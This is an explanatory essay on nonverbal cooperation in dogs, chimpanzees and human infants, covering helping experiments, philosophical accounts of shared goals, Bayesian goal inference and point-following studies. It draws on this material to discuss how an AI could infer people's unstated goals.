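# What nonverbal cooperation in animals and infants shows about alignment without instructions

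## What it means to share a goal without words

Nonverbal cooperation is cooperation between agents who do not use language to settle what each should do. Dogs, human infants and chimpanzees all cooperate this way, or appear to. Psychologists and philosophers study it largely to find out how much one creature must understand of another before the two can act together. An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, when it acts for the goals of the people it serves, including the many goals nobody has stated. An infant who helps an adult before being asked does something similar.

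Suppose a man hanging up washing drops a clothespin and reaches for it but can't get it. A toddler who has been watching picks it up and hands it to him. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) staged mishaps like this for eighteen-month-olds, including one with a clothespin. Most of the help came before the adult had spoken or even looked at the child.

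To help the man, the toddler needs three things. She must understand his goal (to have the clothespin in his hand) as distinct from his movement (stretching out his arm). She must also want him to achieve it, since helping takes effort and brings her nothing. Warneken and Tomasello name both requirements, and add to the first that the helper must understand what is stopping the other person. Finally, she must be physically able to help, with working legs and hands and a clear path across the floor. A child can easily lack one of these while having the other two. She may understand the reach but want the clothespin for herself, be willing to help but believe the man threw it away, or understand and want to help but be strapped into a high chair.

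### Parallel, adopted and joint goals

The handover looks the same whatever the toddler's motive. She may simply enjoy picking things up off the floor and putting them into people's hands. In that case she and the man have parallel goals, meaning that each pursues their own end and their compatible actions happen to serve both. Two strangers cycling side by side are in the same position, unlike two sisters cycling to school together. Both examples come from *Origins of Mind*, a lecture course by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill. Biologists speak of by-product mutualism when animals that each act selfishly benefit from one another's presence. *Joint Action without Mutual Beliefs* (Figà Talamanca, 2021) discusses the possibility that some group hunts work this way.

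Parallel goals made research on toddlers hard to interpret. Earlier studies had found that small children readily join in household chores, but Warneken and Tomasello point out that those studies had no control condition, so nobody could tell whether the children were helping or just liked the chore. In their own experiments, the adult sometimes threw an object down on purpose instead of dropping it by accident. A child who just enjoys fetching should fetch it in both cases.

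The toddler may instead have adopted the man's goal. She acts so that he will have the clothespin, because he wants it. Psychologists call this instrumental helping when the other person is struggling to reach a practical goal. It is one-sided, because he need not expect her help or even know she is in the room until she hands him the clothespin. If he stops wanting it, she no longer has a reason to fetch it, and if somebody else fetches it first, she has no grounds for complaint. Alignment, as defined above, requires only that she adopt his goal in this way.

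Partners have a joint goal when they aim to do something together and each relies on the other to do their part. For example, a toddler might take charge of the clothespins and pass them up one at a time while a man pins the sheets. If she wanders off, he may call her back. If he finishes the job while her back is turned, she may well be cross even though the sheets are hung, because her goal was to hang them with him.

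*Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to infer a child's goal from whether she is pleased or displeased with a result. A child approaches a closed box with a pair of scissors. If someone opens the box before she arrives, she will be pleased if her goal was an open box, and displeased if her goal was to cut it open herself. The same reasoning applies to partners whose goal is to do something together. An adult and child building a tower of blocks may look like such partners even when the child is ignoring the adult or only taking turns. A joint goal should show in what the child does when the adult stops. From around nine months, infants do try to restart an interrupted game, for instance by handing the adult an object. But they may only want the fun to resume, and Tomasello and colleagues themselves call this evidence less than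 fully compelling.

### How much must partners understand of each other?

Philosophers have mostly approached shared goals through shared intention, which is supposed to turn several people's separate actions into one joint action. John Searle started with picnickers in a park who each decide independently to run to a central shelter when it rains. He then imagined a dance company performing a piece in the same park with exactly the same running. Only the dancers are acting together, although the two scenes would look the same on film.

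Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the runners intend. Each dancer has an intention of the form "we are running to the shelter", and this "we-intention" is primitive, meaning that no collection of ordinary "I intend" attitudes adds up to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* sets out his argument against building it from simpler parts. In his example, a graduating class of business students have all absorbed Adam Smith. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his selfish interests, and believes that the others intend the same. They all intend to do their part in a common result, but they are not cooperating.

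Searle places a we-intention inside a single person's head, so I can have one about pushing your stalled car with you even when you are only stretching your calves against the bumper, or when I am hallucinating and no one is there. Sharing a goal must therefore require something more between the partners, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle does not say what it is.

Michael Bratman supplies the missing relation, and does it with ordinary intentions. On his account you and I share an intention to paint the house if

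1. each of us intends that we paint it;
2. each of us intends that we do so because of both our intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between us.

If I plan to paint the house green all over and you plan to paint it purple, our subplans do not mesh and we share no intention. Meshing by luck is not enough either, because each of us must also be disposed to make our subplans mesh again if they stop doing so. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, considers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, which includes a duet but not an orchestra under a conductor. His account would therefore not cover an assistant working under a person's direction.

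The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello adopted much of this for the study of infants and apes. In their 2005 paper, he and his colleagues require that partners respond to each other, that each has the goal that "we" do the thing together, and that both understand the two roles well enough to swap them or help each other. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) still requires that each participant have the goal that they act together, and that they know together, "in common ground", that both have it. Common ground can be written out as an endless series of beliefs (I believe it, you believe it, I believe that you believe it, and so on), but Figà Talamanca argues that an individual needs only to be aware of something and to judge whether the partner is aware of it too. Tomasello holds that only humans form joint goals in his sense, but acknowledges that other researchers dispute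 this, mainly in the case of chimpanzees and orangutans.

Butterfill (2011), in *Joint Action and Development*, thinks Bratman's conditions are too demanding for toddlers to meet, because they require intentions about other people's intentions, a sophisticated kind of mind-reading. Several psychologists, including Tomasello, have proposed that children come to understand minds partly by doing things with others. But acting together could hardly help produce that understanding if it already required it.

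Carpenter (2009) takes the opposite view. She applies Bratman's definition to infants and credits one-year-olds with its main ingredients, including a fair grasp of others' goals and of what they and a partner both know. The planning experiments collected in *Origins of Mind* do not support this view. In one, a person has to pass a tool to a partner, who can use it properly only if the first person picked it up by the right end. Three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when working alone but not when working with a partner, while seven-year-olds managed to plan for a partner with practice. In another task, five-year-olds were already quite skilled at anticipating what a partner would do. The two results disagree about five-year-olds, but neither gives much reason to think that an eighteen-month-old could plan around a partner's actions.

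Butterfill replaces shared intentions with what he calls a shared goal. In his example, two men, Amin and Bertram, each want to get a large barrel into a boat. On his account, they share this goal when four conditions hold: both men's actions are directed to getting the barrel into the boat; each can identify the other as his partner; each expects the other to act towards that outcome; and each expects the outcome to be the common effect of their actions. Neither man has to think about intentions. He only has to recognise that an action is directed at a result, and his expectations need not be beliefs. The conditions still exclude cases where people produce an effect together without sharing a goal. If Thomas hauls on one end of a boat without knowing that Illaria is pushing the other, they move it together but have no shared goal, much as ants can kill a large insect that none of them could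 kill alone.

*Shared Goals and Development* (2015), a reply to Butterfill's proposal, offers a counterexample in which the proposed expectations don't let partners choose means suited to acting together instead of alone, which is one of the things they are meant to do. It then suggests an amendment that a small child could still satisfy. An account this undemanding looks right for toddlers and animals. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* likewise starts from the observation that small children and some animals are clearly capable of sophisticated social interaction, though they do not make plans in Bratman's sense. A joint goal as defined earlier, with each partner counting on the other's part, requires expectations of roughly Butterfill's kind but not intentions about intentions.

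### Working out a goal from an action

All of these accounts, except for merely parallel goals, assume that one agent can tell what another is after. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a mathematical account of how. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it cheaply. An observer runs this backwards, starting with the actions and asking which goal would have made them sensible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

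P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, how probable the goal seemed before the agent moved. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, how probable the movement would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then scales the products so they sum to one.

Some invented numbers show the rule at work on the clothespin. Let there be two candidates, that the man wants it and that he does not, with a prior of 0.5 each. Say that he would reach towards it with probability 0.8 if he wanted it, and with probability 0.1 if he did not (he might be easing his back). Then, after a reach,

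P(wants it | reach) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

Now suppose that he throws the clothespin down instead. People seldom throw down what they want, so let the probability of a throw be 0.1 if he wants it and 0.7 if he does not:

P(wants it | throw) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

In both cases a clothespin is lying on the floor. A helper that reacts to clothespins on floors will fetch it both times, while a helper that infers goals will fetch it after the reach and leave it after the throw. Context also matters because it changes the prior. If the washing is already up and the prior probability that he wants another clothespin is only 0.1, the same reach raises it to about 0.47, and the toddler might reasonably wait.

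Baker and colleagues derive the likelihoods from an assumption of approximate rationality, which is that agents tend to take the route to their goals that requires less effort, with some noise. A parameter β sets how strong this tendency is. In their first experiment, the best-fitting value was β = 2, which makes an action about seven times as likely as its only alternative if it takes one unit less effort. Sixteen people in that experiment watched dots, introduced to them as aliens, move through simple mazes, and judged which of three marked places each dot was heading for. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for a place that it could have reached more quickly through the gap. They did not draw this inference from the same path when the wall was solid.

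The other way to get likelihoods is to estimate them from a large record of agents' past behavior, which may work well in familiar settings. According to Baker and colleagues, the advantage of the rationality assumption is that it yields predictions for situations no one has recorded.

In easy cases the two are hard to tell apart, and much simpler methods can do as well as either. The study included a rule of thumb that an agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards. For many paths, this rule gave much the same answers as the full calculation, and only the more roundabout paths distinguished the two methods. A similar difficulty arises in research on infants. Six-month-olds expect a hand to keep reaching for the object it reached for before. Baker and colleagues count this as seeing a goal, but Tomasello and colleagues attribute it to familiarity with what people usually do, and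 credit infants with a grasp of goals only from about nine months.

Nothing in Bayes' rule makes anyone helpful, either. A rival who puts the probability at 0.89 knows exactly which clothespin to grab first.

### Training by reward, training by imitation, and instructions

Reward-only training shapes behaviour solely by scoring its results. The learner tries something, receives a score, and becomes slightly more likely to repeat it if the score was high. Engineers could train a robot to fetch clothespins by giving it a point whenever a dropped clothespin ended up in the man's hand, and letting it practise many thousands of times. They would not build in a separate representation of what the man wants, but one might develop anyway. If the robot also lost a point for returning things he had thrown away, it would score best by telling drops from throws, and it could develop something that tracks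 his goal as it learned to do so. An assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start, is not reward-only training in this sense, because its designers build the person's unknown goal into the problem.

Imitation-only training shapes behaviour by copying recorded actions. The engineers would record people fetching clothespins and train the robot to make the movement that the person made in each situation. They would judge the robot by how closely it matches the recordings, whether or not anyone gets his clothespin. Any expectations such a robot has about what people with a given goal will do come from the recordings, so it would probably have trouble in situations they do not cover. But learning the goals behind the recordings might be the easiest way to reproduce a large and varied set of them, so here too the definition leaves open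 whether the robot has learned those goals. Developers of large language models usually combine the methods, training first on imitation of human text and then with reward.

An instruction is a statement in language of what someone is to do, such as "pass me the clothespin". Cooperation without instructions excludes these, whether spoken, signed or typed, but allows outstretched arms, pointing, glances and calls. It also allows ostensive cues, which are signals such as eye contact or calling a name that mark what follows as meant for the receiver. Some cases are borderline. In Warneken and Tomasello's trials, an adult who had gone twenty seconds without help would name the object aloud ("My marker!"), which is a broad verbal hint but doesn't say what to do. The exclusion applies only to the episode itself, since toddlers and pet dogs have heard people talk all their lives. Pointing is the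 most useful of the permitted signals to study, because a person who points clearly means to tell the receiver something, while the receiver may follow the finger out of habit or because it understands what the pointing is for.

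## Dogs following a pointing finger

The standard way to test whether an animal can use pointing is the object-choice task, in which an experimenter hides food in one of several containers (usually two for dogs) and then indicates which. The experimenter kneels facing the dog, with two identical cups in front of her, while a handler holds the dog a metre or two away. She shows the dog a piece of food and slips it under one of the cups behind a screen, so the dog knows there is food but not where. Then she removes the screen, slides the cups apart and points at the right one. The handler lets go, and the first cup the dog touches counts as its choice. The dog gets the food only if it chose correctly.

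A dog that picks cups at random will be right half the time. Over six trials it has a 1 in 64 chance of being right every time, and a 7 in 64 chance (about 11%) of being right at least five times. So a dog with only six trials has to get all of them right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and researchers mostly compare a group's average with 50% instead. These averages can sound more impressive than they are. Suppose that a dog follows the point on a fraction f of trials and guesses on the rest. Its share of correct choices, c, is then

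c = f + (1 − f)/2, which gives f = 2c − 1

so a dog that scores 75% may have followed the point only half the time.

Dogs have very good noses, so experimenters often make both cups smell of food by rubbing them with sausage or taping a treat inside. They may also run trials with no gesture. Dogs that could smell which cup held the food would do well on these trials, but as a group they choose at random.

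A dog could also pass by heading for the hand, since food tends to come from hands. To prevent this, experimenters usually use a momentary point, which they hold for a few seconds and end before the handler lets the dog go. By then the hand is back at the experimenter's side, no nearer to one cup than the other. In some experiments, dogs have tended to go to the container a person pointed at even when the person moved towards the other one. But a moving hand may also draw the dog's eyes to one side, and the dog may then just go the way it is looking. The handler, who is often the dog's owner, could also give the answer away, so some experimenters blindfold the handler.

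### Dogs, wolves and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees find this task hard. They will follow a person's gaze past distractions and behind barriers, but most choose at random when a person looks at, points to or taps the right container. Those that learn typically need dozens of trials, while many dogs succeed from the first. In 2002 a team from Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology published four experiments on where dogs get this skill.

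The team considered three explanations. Dogs might have inherited the skill from wolves, which hunt in packs and have to keep track of one another. In that case, wolves should do as well as dogs. Dogs might instead learn it by living with people, in which case puppies with little human contact should do badly. Or domestication might have produced it, if the dogs that read people best tended to leave more puppies. Dogs should then do better than wolves, and their upbringing should matter little.

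In the first experiment, a person reached towards the container of hidden food, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of eleven dogs used this help, compared with two of eleven chimpanzees. The second experiment compared seven dogs with seven human-raised wolves. The person either pointed, pointed and looked, or did both while tapping the bowl. Dogs did better than wolves with each cue, but not when the person gave none. Every dog beat chance on at least one cue, but no wolf did. As a group, though, the wolves scored above chance when the person looked and pointed. Wolves also did as well as dogs at remembering where they had seen a person put food, which makes it less likely that they were just bad at tests run by humans.

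The last experiment used 32 puppies between nine and twenty-six weeks old. Some had lived with families, and others had stayed with their littermates in a kennel, where they saw people for only a few minutes a day. The kennel puppies did as well as the family puppies, and older puppies did no better than younger ones. The puppies also didn't improve during the test. The team concluded that domestication was the best explanation for these results.

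These experiments were very small, so finding no difference between the two groups of puppies is weak evidence that there is none. The kennel puppies also had some experience with people, since their caretakers presumably brought them food. The comparison with chimpanzees is even less conclusive, because dogs and chimpanzees differ in how they live with people as well as in their ancestry.

### Domestication or experience?

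In 2021, researchers at Duke University reported tests of 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. The wolves had lived with people almost around the clock from soon after birth, while the dogs had stayed mostly with their mothers and littermates. The dogs still followed human gestures better, so greater contact with people cannot explain their lead. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. But the dog puppies were also much readier to approach a stranger, and an animal that is nervous of the person pointing may do badly even if it understands the gesture.

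Another study published that year looked at differences among dogs. It tested 375 puppies at around eight weeks old, when they had spent most of their lives with their littermates, according to Popular Science's *Puppies are born ready to communicate with people*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the puppies chose correctly about two-thirds of the time when a person gestured, and about half the time when they could rely only on smell. The researchers found no evidence that the puppies needed to learn the skill during the test. They knew each puppy's pedigree, so they could also check whether closely related puppies had similar scores. Axios' *Dogs understand social cues from early age, study finds* (2021) reports their estimate that genetic factors accounted for more than 40% of the variation in point-following and in attention to human faces. The estimate was lower for using a marker placed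 beside a cup.

This estimate is a heritability, which is easy to misread. Heritability is the share of the differences within a particular population that comes from genetic differences:

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

Here V_G is the variance due to genes and V_E is the variance due to everything else. With invented values of 4 and 6, heritability is 0.4. If the same puppies grew up in places as different as a family flat, a kennel and a city street, V_E might rise to 16, and heritability would fall to 0.2 without any change in their genes. All 375 puppies were Labradors, golden retrievers or crosses of the two, and came from one organisation that trains service dogs. Their upbringings were probably more alike than those of dogs in general, which would raise the heritability estimate.

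Heritability also can't show why dogs differ from wolves. Dogs have four legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number among dogs is close to zero, because nearly all the variation comes from accidents. Zachary Silver, a graduate student at Yale, told Axios that the puppy results suggest humans actively selected for the ability to follow pointing early in domestication. Heritable variation would have let them do so, but variation among service-dog puppies today is poor evidence of what people selected for thousands of years ago.

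Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010) argue in *What did domestication do to dogs* that dogs learn to follow pointing through experience. Under their Two Stage Hypothesis, an animal must first accept humans as companions, and then learns by conditioning to follow human limbs. It comes to associate the limb with what tends to come next, such as food. This explanation doesn't require a special inherited ability to understand gestures.

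The same three psychologists had reported in 2008 that wolves could follow a momentary point without training if they had grown up with people and interacted with them daily. Pet dogs tested indoors followed it too, but pet dogs tested outdoors and shelter dogs did not. The wolves' success shows that domestication isn't necessary for the skill, but not that wolves acquire it as easily as dogs, because these wolves had far more human contact than the kennel puppies. The outdoor result is a problem for both sides, and I think most of all for anyone comparing species. If testing a dog outdoors can make it fail, a wolf's failure may also be due to where it was tested.

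Shelter dogs differ from pets in many ways besides experience with people. They may be stressed, and whatever led their owners to give them up may also affect how they behave in a test. But other dogs also do badly. In *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025) cite a series of studies in which dogs with less exposure to humans performed relatively poorly. One found that golden and Labrador retrievers living in kennels did not follow pointing. The 375 successful puppies were the same breeds, so breed is unlikely to explain the failure.

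Dogs don't need to live in a human home to follow pointing, either. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (Bräuer, Bender and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which free-ranging dogs in India followed pointing about as well as Western dogs did. But street dogs also meet many people and may have good reason to watch their hands.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Wobber (2009), who favours domestication, accepts that wolf pups can use human cues after enough exposure and that dogs get better at it with further training, but argues that domestication made dogs motivated to read people in a cooperative setting from early in life. The Two Stage Hypothesis also depends on dogs accepting people, which domestication has plainly made easier. The two sides still disagree about whether dogs inherit anything specifically for reading gestures, beyond being comfortable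 with people and quick to learn from them. The puppies are the best evidence that they do, but eight weeks is long enough to learn that hands bring food, and an absence of learning during the test does not rule out learning before it.

### How reliably do dogs follow a point?

A larger experiment has since suggested that dogs follow pointing less reliably than they first appeared to. Young children follow pointing only after an ostensive cue, such as eye contact, hearing their name or the high-pitched voice people use with infants. If dogs also take pointing as a message, these cues should affect whether they follow it. In one earlier experiment, dogs followed a point when the experimenter made eye contact, but not when she looked down at her arm.

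*ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 455 dogs at 20 research sites. The ManyDogs Project, an international consortium of dog researchers, fixed its method and analysis before collecting the data. Each dog had eight trials in which the experimenter made eye contact and called it by name before pointing, and eight in which she looked down and cleared her throat instead. In both conditions she pointed across her body at the cup for two seconds without looking at it.

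The dogs chose correctly 53% of the time when the point came with eye contact and their name, and 52% of the time when it didn't. Both figures were significantly above chance, but they did not differ significantly from each other. By the formula given earlier, the dogs could have reached these scores by following the point on only about 6% and 4% of trials. Many dogs kept choosing the same side. On trials without a gesture, they scored 51%, not significantly above chance.

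This result leaves open whether eye contact makes a difference to dogs. The ManyDogs Project acknowledges that the comparison can't show much when dogs barely follow the pointing in either condition. Its pilot study of 61 dogs in Vienna had found 60% correct with the ostensive cues and 53% without, a significant difference. Still, that difference disappeared in a sample seven times as large, which is a reason to be cautious about small studies that found one.

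Why the dogs did so badly is unclear. The gesture may have been too hard to notice, but dogs in two earlier studies scored around 70% with a similar gesture that should have been harder to follow, because it lasted only a second and the fingertip was four times as far from the cup. Several sites reported that some of the ManyDogs dogs were anxious, and 235 of the 704 dogs that began did not finish. Handlers at 12 of the 20 sites also kept their eyes open when they should have shut them, although dogs did no better at sites where handlers could have seen the answer. The consortium suggests that publication bias may have exaggerated the earlier success rates, since journals tend to prefer positive results. This seems likely to explain part of the difference, but it can hardly explain all of it, because later studies with easier gestures have again found that dogs follow pointing quite well.

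Bräuer and colleagues tested hunting dogs in rural parts of Germany, Mongolia, Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu. The experimenter called each dog's name and then pointed at a cup from close by, using the arm on the same side as the cup. Dogs were right 75.6% of the time in Germany, 67% to 70% in Mongolia, Madagascar and Peru, and 58.6% in Vanuatu. Dogs in Germany, Mongolia and Madagascar beat chance as groups, but those in Vanuatu and Peru did not, and only eight Peruvian dogs provided usable data.

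The differences between countries were not statistically significant (p = 0.075), and Bräuer and colleagues stress how alike the dogs were. I would put it less strongly, because the gap of 17 percentage points between Germany and Vanuatu is large, and with samples this size a real difference could easily go undetected. German hunting dogs train for obedience and have to pass exams, so they may be used to being tested. Some dogs elsewhere had never learned to let their owners hold them back or to eat from a cup. Owners' reports of how close they were to their dogs did not predict which dogs would follow the point.

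Vanuatu's dogs may also be used to leading people, because hunters there depend on them to find wild pigs in dense forest. In another of the tests, a dog saw the experimenter put food in one of four cups out of its reach, and its owner then had to use the dog's behaviour to work out which cup held the food. Owners in Vanuatu chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 56% in Germany and the 25% expected from guessing.

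### A cue for food, a command or an offer of information?

A dog could interpret a pointing finger in at least three ways. It may have learned that food tends to turn up near where hands have been. It may take the point as a command to go over there. Or it may understand that the person knows where the food is and is telling it so that it can find the food. In an ordinary object-choice trial, all three interpretations lead the dog to the same cup, so running more of these trials cannot distinguish between them.

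Völter and colleagues recorded where twenty pet dogs looked, using goggles with a camera that tracked one eye. The experimenter always called the dog's name and looked at the dog first. Then she pointed at the correct bowl, looked at it, did both, pretended to throw a ball towards it, or did nothing. The fake throw is a good control because it tests whether any sideways hand movement is enough to direct the dog.

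The dogs chose correctly 72% of the time when the experimenter pointed and looked, and 64% when she only pointed. When she only looked, they chose correctly 57% of the time, which was not significantly above chance, and after the fake throw, 50%. The throw shifted the dogs' gaze toward the correct side about as far as pointing did, but not to the bowl. When the experimenter pointed and looked, the dogs' gaze often moved from her face to her hand and then to the bowl. Dogs that had looked at the correct bowl before choosing picked it 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those that had not.

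This is decent evidence that dogs don't just follow the direction of a moving hand. Völter and colleagues take it to suggest that dogs are sensitive to what a pointing gesture refers to. But the pointing hand stayed within 15 to 30 centimetres of the bowl for three seconds, whereas the throwing hand went straight back behind the experimenter. A dog that had only learned to search near hands would therefore also look at the bowl after a point and not after a throw. A ball may also make a dog think of playing instead of food. Völter and colleagues themselves raise a simpler possible explanation for the advantage of adding a look. Dogs may find it hard to look away from someone who is staring at them, and when the experimenter turned to the bowl they were free to look elsewhere.

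The main evidence for the theory that pointing is a learned cue for food is that dogs with less experience of people follow pointing less well. The theory also explains why wolves can succeed after enough contact with people. The effect of eye contact is harder for it to explain, because a hand should predict food whether or not the person is looking at the dog. But dogs may just be more attentive after someone has addressed them. In one experiment, clapping before the point also seemed to help, and a clap is unlikely to show a dog that a message is meant for it. The ManyDogs Project argues, fairly, that its dogs should have responded more strongly if they had learned to connect pointing with treats, but their weak response counts equally against the idea that they felt obliged to obey.

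The best evidence that dogs treat pointing as a command comes from experiments in which they seem to follow a point against their own interests. Dogs sometimes go to the container a person indicates even when they know it is empty and the food is in the other one, though not every study has found this. This looks more like obedience than like using information. However, infants make comparable mistakes after an adult has addressed them, and some psychologists explain these as trust in a teacher. In another experiment, a person pointed at one of two toys and then swapped their positions. Dogs tended to go to the place the person had pointed to rather than to the toy. We would expect this if dogs took pointing to mean "go there", but also if they had learned that good things turn up where people point.

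If dogs treat pointing as an order, more trainable dogs might follow it more reliably. In the ManyDogs study, owners' questionnaire ratings of their dogs' trainability did not predict success, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the dogs hardly followed the pointing. The German hunting dogs fit the idea somewhat better, since they came fastest when called and also had the highest score for following a point. However, the difference in pointing scores was not significant, and the dogs' familiarity with tests might explain both results.

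Some evidence also supports the idea that dogs understand pointing as information. When experimenters pointed at an empty spot, dogs kept searching there for some time, as if they expected to find something. A dog that was only obeying an order to go there should have stopped once it arrived. In another study, dogs that had first had some training with pointing followed a person's gaze to a bowl, but not when the person looked above the bowl, which suggests that direction alone isn't enough. Both findings are evidence against the view that dogs treat these cues as bare commands, but a dog that has learned to expect food where people point would also search an empty spot, and might well learn to ignore a gaze that lands on the wall.

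I have not seen a result that only the information reading can explain. That reading requires the dog to represent that the person knows where the food is and wants the dog to find it. A helpful experiment would vary what the person knows or wants while keeping the gesture the same. For now, the simplest view is that dogs learn pointing as a signal worth following, that they learn it unusually early and easily, probably in part because of domestication, and that they respond better when someone has their attention. Some dogs may also treat it as an order. Dogs learn commands too, so both explanations can be true of the same dog.

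### Does following a point involve a shared goal?

Whether the dog and the person share a goal depends partly on how the dog understands the point. Butterfill's account of a shared goal, the least demanding of those described earlier, requires each partner to expect the other to act towards the same outcome. A dog that has learned to search near hands need not expect anything of the person. If it takes the point as a command, it has some grasp of what she wants it to do, but perhaps not of the outcome she wants. It comes close to meeting Butterfill's conditions only if it understands her as helping it find the food.

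Following a point in the object-choice task would not show that the dog had adopted anyone else's goal. The dog wants the food and gets to eat it. From the dog's perspective, at least, the person is the one helping, and the dog only has to use her help. People can follow a signpost without caring about the council that put it up. Parallel goals are therefore enough to explain the behaviour, which is best described as responding to a signal that leads to food.

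The task also rewards every correct choice with food. A learner shaped only by reward could pass it without representing the experimenter's goal, so passing does not show that a dog represents that goal. A test of whether a dog will act for a person's goal needs a person who wants something, such as an owner searching for a lost object, and a dog that has nothing to gain by finding it.

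## Infants helping a stranger

The dropped clothespin was one of ten mishaps in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment. The 24 infants had nothing to gain by helping a man they had just met, unlike dogs that follow a point to food. Eighteen-month-olds are "prelinguistic or just-linguistic", as Warneken and Tomasello put it, so they could hardly have asked him what he needed.

### Ten mishaps and their controls

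In several of the mishaps, the man couldn't reach something, such as the clothespin, a marker or a ball of crumpled paper. In others an obstacle stopped him, such as the closed doors of a cabinet, which he bumped into with his arms full of magazines. Sometimes he got the wrong result, such as when a book slid off the stack he was trying to put it on. Sometimes he used the wrong means. After a spoon fell through a hole in a box, he groped for it through the hole, apparently unaware that the box had a flap in its side.

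Every mishap had a control in which something similar happened without causing the man a problem. For example, he threw the marker down, laid the book beside the stack or tossed the spoon into the box on purpose. Each infant saw five of the tasks as mishaps and the other five as controls, so each comparison was between twelve infants who saw the mishap and twelve who saw the control. After a mishap, the man looked only at the object for ten seconds, then began glancing between the object and the infant. He never thanked or rewarded an infant who helped.

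In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often after the mishap than in the control. At the usual 5% threshold, ten tests would produce about 0.5 false positives on average by luck alone, so luck is a poor explanation for six. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, but that is a lenient measure because each had five or more chances. Their speed is more impressive, since infants who helped took 5.2 seconds on average and 84% of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the infant.

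Some of the controls are better than others. When the man threw the marker down, he also didn't reach for it. An infant who had merely learned to put things into outstretched hands would therefore help after the mishap and not in the control, without knowing what he wanted. The cabinet task is harder to pass with a learned habit like this. In both conditions the man bumped into the closed doors with his arms full of magazines, but in the control he was trying to lift them onto the top of the cabinet. Infants opened the doors significantly more often when he was trying to put the magazines inside. It is hard to tell from the bump alone which he wants, so the infants must have used something else about the scene. This makes the cabinet task some of the best evidence that eighteen-month-olds respond to a goal and not just to a familiar movement.

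### Three chimpanzees

Warneken and Tomasello gave slightly modified versions of the tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees, one aged three and two aged four and a half. The person who needed help was a caretaker they saw every day. In the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch something after a mishap and 13 in the control. Alex fetched five objects after mishaps and none in the control, Annet nine and none, and Alexandra ten and three. All three differences were statistically significant.

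The chimpanzees took 12.9 seconds on average to help, more than twice as long as the infants, and more often held on to the object before giving it up. The caretaker also had to call them by name to keep their attention. They did not help reliably in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, even in two extra tasks that made the caretaker's problem more obvious and left more time to respond.

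Warneken and Tomasello suggest that chimpanzees are willing to help but can't always tell what help a person needs. An outstretched arm shows both the goal and how to help. But past rewards could also explain some of the chimpanzees' helping. People had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching things that were out of reach, and fetching a dropped sponge is similar to handing over one already in the hand. The study also tested only three hand-reared chimpanzees with a favourite caretaker, which is weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. Later experiments have tested far more chimpanzees, as well as dogs.

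### Helping at fourteen months

Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, gave 24 fourteen-month-olds the six tasks in which the older infants had helped. Eighteen helped at least once. They helped in 28% of the trials with a mishap, or 39% counting only the reaching tasks. Those who helped were again quick, taking 6.9 seconds on average, and 71% of their helpful acts came before the man looked at them.

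This time, though, only the three reaching tasks showed a significant difference from the controls. The clothespin result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The infants did no better than the controls with the books, the cabinet or the box. They may not have understood what the man wanted, or they may have understood but not known how to help. Some put their hands into the hole in the box and fumbled for the spoon, as he had done.

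A habit of filling outstretched hands is therefore a more serious possibility at fourteen months than at eighteen. Warneken and Tomasello consider a similar idea, that the infants took the reach as a request. They reply that people usually make requests with words and eye contact, and most of the help came before either. The infants also held on to the object before handing it over in only a quarter of cases, when the man would have been reaching towards something in their hands. This reasonably answers the idea that the infants were obeying a request, but a habit would not need words or eye contact to set it off.

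### Paying toddlers to help

If infants help because they have been rewarded for it before, rewarding them should make them help more, or at least not less. Research on older children suggested that rewards might have the opposite effect. In a 1973 experiment, three- to five-year-olds who enjoyed drawing became less keen on it after drawing to earn a reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. One common explanation is that the child starts to see the activity as a way of getting the reward, and loses interest once the reward stops.

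Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, looked for this effect in helping. A woman at a desk dropped pens, paper balls and similar objects and reached for them without success. When a child in the reward group handed one back, she gave the child a toy cube and said "For this, you get a cube." The cubes were appealing because they jingled when the child dropped them into a machine containing a xylophone. She thanked and praised children in a second group by name. With a third group, she took the object and carried on.

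After a child had helped five times, the woman stopped giving cubes or praise, and the child had nine more chances to help. To make helping less automatic, the experimenters put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so that a child who was playing with it had to leave it to help. Children who had received cubes helped on 53% of these trials, those who had received praise on 81%, and those who had received nothing on 89%. The cube group helped significantly less than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

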